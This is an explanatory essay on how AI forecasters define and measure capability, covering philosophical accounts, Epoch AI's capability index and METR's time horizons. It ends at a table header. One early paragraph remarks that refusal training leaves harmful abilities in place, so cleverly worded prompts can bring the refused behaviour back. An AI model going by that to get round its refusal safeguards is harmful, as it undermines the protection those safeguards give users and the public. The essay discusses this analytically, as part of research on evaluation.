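# What "capability" means in AI forecasting: general, task-specific and deployed measures

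## What forecasters mean by capability

In AI forecasting, capability means what an AI system can do. Forecasters estimate how capable systems have become, project the trend, and predict when it will reach some target, such as matching human workers or remaking the economy. The word alone doesn't specify which tasks count, what help the system gets, how often it has to succeed or how to measure the result. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) still listed the lack of a rigorous conception of capabilities among the field's open problems.

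People who accept the same test results can disagree about how capable AI is. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI transforms the world within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects gradual change and published *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor in the same month. That November, the two camps wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that the best AI systems will probably saturate existing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) by 2028, scoring near the maximum. They also agree that high scores do not amount to automating real work.

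Narayanan and Kapoor hold that transformative effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)", a line quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Kokotajlo's group replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make present judgements about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Much of the disagreement is about whether that loop will start and how far it will run. Some of it seems to be about what to count, since Kokotajlo's group looks at what systems could do, above all in AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at what people get done with them.

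### Succeeding when it tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to "try". Their proposal refines a naive test, in which an evaluator gives the model one problem and credits it with the ability if it answers correctly.

Even for the naive test of whether a model can do X, the evaluator has to make two decisions in advance. The first is what counts as doing X, which the evaluator defines by choosing a set of problems and a rule for success on each. For adding two-digit numbers, the problems are pairs of numbers and the rule is that the output equals their sum. The second is the background conditions, which are the wording of the prompt, the method of drawing an answer from the model's probabilities, and any tools the model can use.

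A single success is weak evidence that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every fragment of text at random. With enough luck it will output any correct answer, but hardly anyone would say it can do arithmetic. A capable model has to succeed reliably across many problems. It may still fail with one prompt and succeed with another, so a single failure doesn't show that it lacks the capability. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners already work with a definition that reflects both points: a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X.

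Harding and Sharadin think this is still too generous. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model hasn't added the numbers. So they require that there be some background conditions in which the model does X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X. They use "trying" as shorthand for that explanation, without implying anything about intentions inside the model. They also offer a behavioural check. The output should change if the evaluator changes 23 to 24, but not if the evaluator replaces "+" with "plus". The evaluator discards answers that fail this check and counts successes among the rest.

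In the notation of probability (which is not theirs), the capability claim is that P(success | attempt, *B*) is high for some background conditions *B*. What an observer sees under any particular *B* is a product:

P(successful attempt | *B*) = P(attempt | *B*) × P(success | attempt, *B*)

A model can score low on a task because it doesn't attempt the task or because it fails when it does. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it less likely to attempt them and leaves its ability to carry them out unchanged, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can bring the behaviour back. Showing a model a few worked examples helps partly by making clear which task the user wants, so the model is more likely to attempt it. Prompting it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

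Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and the behaviour on a given occasion performance. A failed test does not always show that the ability is missing. For example, the score of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on a coding task appeared to collapse between two updates. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, who traced the drop to a scoring rule that could not handle a superficial change in how the model formatted its code. A passed test can also mislead. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, did well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers then found that three simple tricks explained most of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on sentences built so that the tricks gave wrong answers. Its success on the standard tests had shown only that it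 could handle the sort of sentence they contained.

Harding and Sharadin's account makes it much easier to show that a model can do something than that it cannot, because success need only occur under "some background conditions" and an evaluator can try only a handful of the unlimited possible set-ups. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that ruling out a capability is especially hard in practice because what a general-purpose system does depends on how skilfully the user asks. Harding and Sharadin also concede a counterexample. If training ensured that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true.

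A capability claim can be about a model alone or about the model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as the two combined. Harding and Sharadin usually class such software with the background conditions, though they allow that an elaborate harness can amount to a new model. The harness can greatly affect scores. With the test-maker's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 99.9%, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the standard harness lets the model keep notes of its own choosing, while the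 adapted one also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

If the claim is about the bare model, the lower score understates its competence. If it is about the model and harness together, the two scores belong to different systems with different levels of ability. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between model and harness as largely a convention, which seems right, but a forecaster has to use the same convention along the whole trend line, or improvements in the harness will look like improvements in the model.

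### General, task-specific and deployed capability

We can use the philosophical account to determine whether a model can do a given thing. Forecasters also want to know how much a system can do, and they use "capability" in three senses to describe this.

General capability is a single level of ability that is supposed to affect performance on many different tasks. The research institute Epoch AI estimates it by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Task-specific (or narrow) capability is ability on one defined kind of task, regardless of ability on others. Evaluators can express it as a success rate or as the length of task a model can finish, as the evaluation organisation METR does with its time horizons for software work. Deployed capability is what systems accomplish when people and firms use them on real work.

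Philosophers' vocabulary is easy to confuse with forecasters'. Harding and Sharadin call an ability "generic" when it is not tied to a particular occasion. A generic ability can still be narrow, such as the ability to add two-digit numbers. They contrast generic ability with ability in a particular deployment. Their running example is Kevin, who has memorised which vases in a set are Ming and which are forgeries. Kevin cannot detect forgeries in general, but an auction house that only shows him vases from that set will find him perfectly reliable. The reverse happens when a company puts a flawless content filter around a model. The model keeps its ability to produce the forbidden text, but users can never access it.

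Deployed capability goes a step beyond either case because it also depends on what users ask for and what they do with the answers, so measuring it requires different evidence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes studies that treat the AI's assistance as an intervention, usually on human subjects, and measure its effect. It calls these impact evaluations. Benchmark results and evidence from actual use can support different conclusions about the same model. In late November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's newest release in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, and he reports that most feedback was negative. This is one reviewer's reading of scattered reactions, but a benchmark that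 fully specifies every task would not detect the problem.

"General-purpose" describes the range of uses a system can serve, whereas "generally capable" describes its level of ability. A small chatbot may have many uses and be mediocre at all of them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats range and level separately. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. A general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act explains as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

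The duties can apply without anyone measuring a model's capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may revise the threshold. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines allow exceptions, such as a model that exceeds this threshold but only transcribes speech.

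So European law uses training compute as a rough sign of a model's range at 10^23 floating-point operations and as grounds for presuming its level at 10^25. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but it is an input and doesn't account for the harness or the compute a model uses on each answer, either of which can change what the system does. Carro and colleagues note that several of the Act's key provisions also use benchmarks.

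### Targets that name an ability and targets that name an effect

The events that forecasters try to date divide along similar lines. Some are levels of ability, the best known being artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at or above human level across most cognitive work. Each author sets the threshold differently. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus keep to an older, cognitive definition, under which a system must reach its goals across a broad range of environments, including new ones. They complain that others have replaced it with economic definitions (the ability to do a large share of economically useful work) or with strong benchmark scores.

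Hardly anyone disputes GPT-6 Astra's scores, but observers disagree about whether it is AGI because they set different thresholds for the term. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said three days after the launch that AGI had arrived. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The consultancy Forrester called Astra an early form of competent AGI, while the AGI Society found the published evidence insufficient. Huang had already said earlier in 2026 that AGI was here, but his working definition was an AI agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* calls that definition modest.

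Katja Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers use a more exact target, high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues tell respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the target measures ability, although "more cheaply" makes it depend partly on price. Forecasters sometimes have to make a prediction precise themselves. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the prediction so that it can be proved true or false.

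Other forecasting targets are defined by AI's effects. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone later split the idea into three levels. Their "narrowly transformative" AI changes one sector or domain, "transformative" AI changes society broadly, and only "radically transformative" AI matches the two historical revolutions. Karnofsky's definition corresponds to their top level, so two forecasts of "transformative AI" may concern events of very different size. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* collects other definitions, including one that requires AI to account for most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of all wages.

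Either kind of target can be met without the other. A laboratory could build a system that meets every ability definition but never release it, and no transformation would follow. A collection of narrow systems could transform an economy even though none of them is generally capable. To get from an ability date to an effect date, a forecaster has to add assumptions about how fast firms and institutions will adopt the technology, which test scores do not measure.

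### Four questions for any capability claim

In any evaluation, Carro and colleagues distinguish the task, the operating context, the criteria for a good answer and the metric. Anyone making a capability claim has to specify all four before it can be compared with another.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, because a model may miss a single item due to ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads its answer. Naming a benchmark or citing one striking success or failure is a poor way to specify which tasks a capability covers.

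A measure of capability depends on the test conditions, including the harness, the tools, the computing budget and any human help. OpenAI says it ran its Astra evaluations in research settings or through its API, and warns that ChatGPT may behave differently.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model's reliable capability as the set of tasks that the model has at least probability δ of solving within a fixed computing budget, where δ is high enough to exclude lucky guesses. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.99 can shrink that set a great deal with no change in the model. No single δ suits every purpose. Someone who wants to hand over bookkeeping needs a high one, while Harding and Sharadin remark that even a single success at producing hate speech may be cause for concern.

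Forecasters measure capability in percentages of tasks solved, index points, hours of human working time and shares of wages. A measure can stop registering differences that still exist. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used benchmarks on which scores had saturated and had judges compare pairs of full records of models' attempts. The records still contained information about capability that the scores no longer captured. In some domains, this information was in the models' reasoning and tool use. A percentage that stays at its ceiling for a year is therefore weak evidence that the models did not improve.

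## Capability as one general quantity

Saturation is the practical reason for wanting a measure of capability broader than any one benchmark. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, went from nearly impossible to too easy in about a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% within months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, which compares that OpenAI model with its rivals, puts the current record at 100%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a broader count in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks had saturated, the older ones more often.

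A general measure would solve the problem if abilities rise together, and on the whole they do. Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 language models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, where 0 would mean the scores were unrelated and 1 would mean they rose in perfect step. A few scores are therefore decent evidence of how a model would do on other tests. If that holds widely enough, forecasters can compare models that have no test in common, including models released years apart.

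*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a single capability number for each model in order to build a price index for AI services. The index needs a measure of quality to distinguish a model that is cheaper for the same quality from one that costs less because it is worse. The paper estimates this number from all the benchmark scores together because no benchmark covers every model on the market, benchmarks drop out of use within the period studied, and relying on any single one would bring its defects into the index. It links older models to newer ones through ten benchmarks that have scores for both generations and still distinguish between recent models.

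### From Spearman to language models

The idea of capability as one general quantity comes from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. He attributed this pattern to a general factor, *g*. Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, is a method for finding a few unobserved quantities that would reproduce the correlations among many tests. A test "loads" on a factor if its scores rise with that factor.

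Burnell and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to language models in 2023 and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes theirs as the first such study. Comprehension explained 33% of the variation that the tests shared, more than either of the other factors. It also correlated with language modelling (0.43), reasoning (0.51) and the logarithm of a model's size (0.70). So although the study separated three abilities, models with more of one usually had more of the others.

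In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reported that a handful of components explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. Within certain families of models, these components rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. That same year, Ilić and Gignac fitted a factor on which every test loads heavily. They named it artificial general ability, by analogy with Spearman's *g*, and found that it correlated with model size at about 0.6. They used a confirmatory approach, specifying a structure in advance and checking whether the scores fitted it. Researchers who estimated the number of factors from the data have since found between one and eight.

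Spearman's critics objected that a general factor summarises correlations between test scores and need not correspond to anything in the brain. Similarly, larger models with more training may improve at everything without any single underlying ability improving. A dependable summary may still be enough for a forecaster who only wants a trend line.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues published in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also funded the work. They point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far more capable, and that two strong recent models would both ace an old test of common sense. Because each benchmark separates models only within a limited range of ability, the method joins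 these ranges into one long scale.

It assumes that model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* follows the equation

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. The slope is steep when the benchmark's problems are about equally hard, since a model that can solve one can solve most of them, and shallow when the benchmark mixes easy and hard problems.

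If two benchmarks both have α = 1, a model that scores 88% on the one with difficulty 1 has C − D = ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so its capability C is about 3. A second model that scores 27% on the other benchmark, with difficulty 4, has C − D = ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, so its C is also about 3. The method gives the two models the same capability even though their raw scores, on different benchmarks, are 61 percentage points apart. The estimate also depends on the slope, α. If the easier benchmark had α = 2, a score of 88% would give a C of about 2.

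The example takes the difficulties as known, but Ho and colleagues have to infer them from the same scores. They can do this because some models are tested on several benchmarks. Suppose a third model scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one. With both slopes at 1, its capability is one unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and two units below the harder one's, so the two difficulties are three units apart. That model's scores put models tested only on the first benchmark on the same scale as models tested only on the second. If no model or chain of models linked the two benchmarks, an analyst could add ten units to the harder benchmark's difficulty and to the capability of every model tested on it, and the equation would predict the scores just as well.

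Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They dropped any model with three or fewer scores, because such models provide little basis for comparing benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch's own evaluations, which use a consistent set-up, and others from outside sources, where the harness often varies. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The program does not use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability over time was not built into the fit.

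The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. That theory uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, whereas Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score, because question-level results often aren't available. This gives them far more data, but splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would make its questions count roughly twice as much, even though no question or answer had changed.

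### The zero and the unit

The equation contains only the difference between C and D, so its predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty. They also stay the same if we double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve the slopes. The scores therefore don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 1.81 and GPT-5 (August 2025) 2.65.

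For the public index, Epoch rescales the paper's scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The gap of 0.84 units between them becomes 20 points, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, differences convert from one scale to the other but ratios have no meaning, so it would be wrong to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

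With one number per model, the fitted equation accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores, and a version with straight lines in place of the S-curve does equally well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average is 81%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues read this pattern as weak evidence that the companies were optimising for different things. They acknowledge that capability is not really one number and say they chose the simplest statistical model to see whether it would be informative.

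The estimates are least reliable at the top of the scale, where a new benchmark may have few high scores. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data lie on the flat part of the curve and the fit tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

### The index since 2023

These are some of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, with the 90% interval around each value.

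| Model | Release | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

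Epoch fits a straight line to the record scores since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch bases its claim that progress has accelerated partly on this difference.

No model in the September data had beaten Fable 5's score from June, and by late August the best score was about 2.5 points below the trend line. The record on Epoch AI's model page has since risen to 173. It probably belongs to Claude Fable 5.2 or to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Epoch's line projected about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. The summer's results alone would have looked like a slowdown and the autumn's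 alone would look like a surge, but the record is still inside the interval, about four months ahead of the central projection.

The Rosetta Stone paper forecasts further ahead. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The rate hardly changed when they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, with a median of 0.54. Extrapolating from late 2025, they projected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, or roughly 190 points on the index. Reaching that level would be equivalent to three more improvements the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

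The forecast depends more on the starting date than on the choice of benchmarks. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse results from earlier years, the rate fell to 0.42 units a year and the projection for 2028 fell to about 3.8, or roughly 177 index points. The record is already within a few points of that with almost two years to go, so the higher forecast from the main analysis is doing better so far.

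Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data by asking what it would have forecast in September 2024. They chose that date to be as unfavourable as possible, because it fell just before reasoning models arrived. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They report that a straight line through the frontier models of the time would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Epoch's later data suggest a larger miss. The line of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, extended to August 2025, reaches only about 138, while GPT-5 scored 150. That line isn't the same forecast, since it includes models up to February 2025 and leaves out the earliest reasoning models, but it suggests that the size of the miss depends a good deal on which models an analyst counts as the old trend. Neither line could have anticipated a new training method. Ho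 and colleagues acknowledge that their own forecast has the same limit. Slower growth in computing or AI's own contribution to research could also make it wrong.

### What a value does and does not mean

According to Epoch AI, an index value is meaningful only when compared with other models' values. Epoch likens the index to an IQ test. For each benchmark, it publishes a curve showing the expected score at any index value, so a value in effect summarises the benchmark scores to expect from a model. A highly specialised model can receive a low value and still be excellent in its field.

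Epoch calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as its general index. If a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 160, and worse on the rest. Epoch also intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which is a stronger claim than that higher scores are better.

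Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. They suggest interpreting scores by comparison with familiar models. For example, o1-mini lies about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Many users found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the estimates make it larger, at about 1 unit compared with 0.6. The users' impression could be wrong, because they had more releases to get used to between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or the estimate could be wrong, because the data on GPT-3 are sparse. Users may also be reacting to speed and price, which the method ignores. Ho and colleagues also try translating their units into the length of task a model can complete, though they call this fairly speculative.

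A model's index value can change even if the model stays the same, because Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds results. New information about a benchmark's difficulty then alters the estimates for every model tested on it. When Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, ProPakistani reported its value as 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By September its value was 162.5, a rise equal to more than a month of progress at the recent rate. The one-point lead was also small compared with the uncertainty in either value, about three points in each direction.

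The choice of tests can also change how the leading models rank. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, revised its composite index twice in a week in September 2026. When GPT-6 Astra launched, it scored 61 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Four days later, Artificial Analysis removed a saturated science test and added new ones, and the scores became 55 and 57. Three days after that, further additions left both models on 53, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports. Neither model had changed. Joint fitting corrects for the fall in scores by assigning harder tests a higher difficulty, but its results still depend on which abilities the tests cover.

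Developers also have an interest in the results and may report only flattering scores, so Epoch adds its own evaluations and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favourable. Developers can still train for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing results on benchmarks that AI companies had cited with results on those they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the cited benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced differences of that size often enough that this one could be due to chance. The test can't rule out optimisation that raises scores on both groups of benchmarks without improving anything else.

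Models with higher index values are not better at every task. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) asked models to forecast quantities by giving a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, and scored the whole range. In some of these tasks, models with higher index values did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.42 in one comparison. The paper cautions against attributing this to capability itself, because models with higher values also tend to be newer and to have had different training. The same caution applies to positive correlations between index values and performance.

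Some figures called ECI use a different scale from Epoch's. Anthropic maintains an internal version that uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of reference notes independent of the institute. Few scores connect the private tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

### Arguments that need a single number

Trend extrapolation is the most common use of a single capability index. A forecaster who wants to extend a trend from five years of AI systems needs a quantity that every system has and that doesn't run into a ceiling. The index gives one line with no upper limit, whereas a profile of twenty abilities gives twenty lines, many of them short, and no date at which "capability" reaches a target. The forecaster still has to work out separately what happens when systems reach 190 points, because the equation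 behind the index doesn't give the answer.

A single figure for how far one developer is behind another also requires a common scale, because on separate benchmarks a company could be three months behind in one subject and eighteen in another. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 with an index value of 149.2. Epoch's trend line for the best models had passed that level in July 2025, so DeepSeek was about nine months behind. Given the uncertainty in DeepSeek's value alone, the gap could be anywhere from seven and a half to eleven months. It may be larger in practice, since Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively.

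*Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the index in this way to measure how far the models tested in academic research are behind the best available. One of its criteria uses a threshold of 12 points, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate. As a check, the study substituted Artificial Analysis's index, which covered only 55% of its 18,574 papers, and the results for two of its hypotheses were in the same direction. Conclusions about who is ahead and roughly by how much may well hold under a different index, even if the exact values change.

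The third kind of argument concerns returns to compute, meaning how much capability a developer gains by training with more of it. Ho and colleagues use the equation

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the return to increasing it and b represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share the same training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. At that rate, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. A single benchmark would give a misleading answer here, since returns would seem to vanish once scores approached 100%.

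Ho and colleagues then used k to estimate how much of the improvement came from better algorithms. At the frontier, b rose by about 0.3 units a year, over half of the total rate of 0.55. This means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year. Forecasters care about this figure because it bears on whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware. The figure is very uncertain. The yearly factor is 4 with k from LLaMA 2 and 20 with k from LLaMA 3.1, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the estimate from the LLaMA 3.1 models was so different. They also lacked the data to test the equation's assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale of training.

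## Capability as the length of task a system can complete

If one model has an index value of 150 and another 160, we know which does better on benchmarks but not what either could do at work. METR instead measures capability by how long tasks take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because they thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Many benchmarks use artificial problems, and their designers often pick ones that are unusually hard for current models, which biases any comparison with people. Benchmarks also saturate, so no single one can usefully compare GPT-2 with o1, which was released almost six years later. Task length, measured in hours of human work, provides the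 same scale for both models.

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a similar measure, which he called t-AGI. A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* to do them. METR's horizon is a much weaker standard because it covers a set of mostly software tasks and requires success only half the time, so a 12-hour horizon does not make a model a 12-hour AGI in Ngo's sense.

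The hours in a time horizon are those a person would need for the task, and the model may take far more or far less time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A 12-hour horizon therefore also doesn't mean that the model can keep working for 12 hours. The distinction matters outside research too, because METR's chart of horizons against release dates has become famous. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

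### Timing people and running models

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to around 30 hours. The last seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. The longer tasks include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writing a script to do it (56 minutes), and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 (eight hours). A computer scores every task.

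METR used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours, to estimate how long the tasks take. The participants were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. METR used the times of successful attempts only. On the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

The participants knew their field but had no experience with the particular task. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An hour on METR's scale is therefore an hour of work for a competent newcomer, and a maintainer might need only a few minutes.

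METR then has each model attempt the tasks in a harness that lets it act as an agent, and records how often the model succeeds. The 2025 paper covered 13 models released since 2019.

### From success rates to a horizon

Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a separate curve to each agent's results:

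P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, but the logarithm of *t* replaces the benchmark's difficulty and the logarithm of *h* replaces the model's capability. Because METR measures difficulty by how long people take rather than by models' scores, its scale is in units of time, and it can place a model on that scale without comparing it with other models.

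When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours, β is 0.6 and the logarithms are base 2. Each doubling of task length lowers the expression inside σ by 0.6. The model's chance of success is about 35% on a 24-hour task, which is σ(−0.6), and about 65% on a 6-hour task, which is σ(0.6).

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the number inside σ equals ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the task must be shorter by a factor of 2^2.31, or about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about 2.4 hours.

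Kwa and colleagues found about the same fivefold gap between the two horizons in 2025, but the gap varies between models. Claude Opus 4.5's first published horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This wider gap implies a β of about 0.4. With the same slope, our 12-hour model would have an 80% horizon of about 65 minutes.

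Gary Marcus considers 50% too low a bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a graph with this threshold does not address reliable performance, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. If we extend the curve with β at 0.6, the 12-hour model would have a 95% horizon of about 24 minutes and a 99% horizon of under 4 minutes. I wouldn't put much weight on these figures, since a handful of faulty tasks could distort them.

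Marcus's objection affects the length of the horizon more than its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons had grown at a similar rate to 50% horizons. If 80% horizons remain a fifth as long, a forecaster who demands 80% reliability has to wait 2.3 doublings longer for any given task length than one who accepts 50%. That is 16 months if horizons double every seven months, and about eight months if they double every 3.6.

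### The series and its doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for a series of leading models. The GPT-5.2 figure follows from Lee's remark that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled it.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
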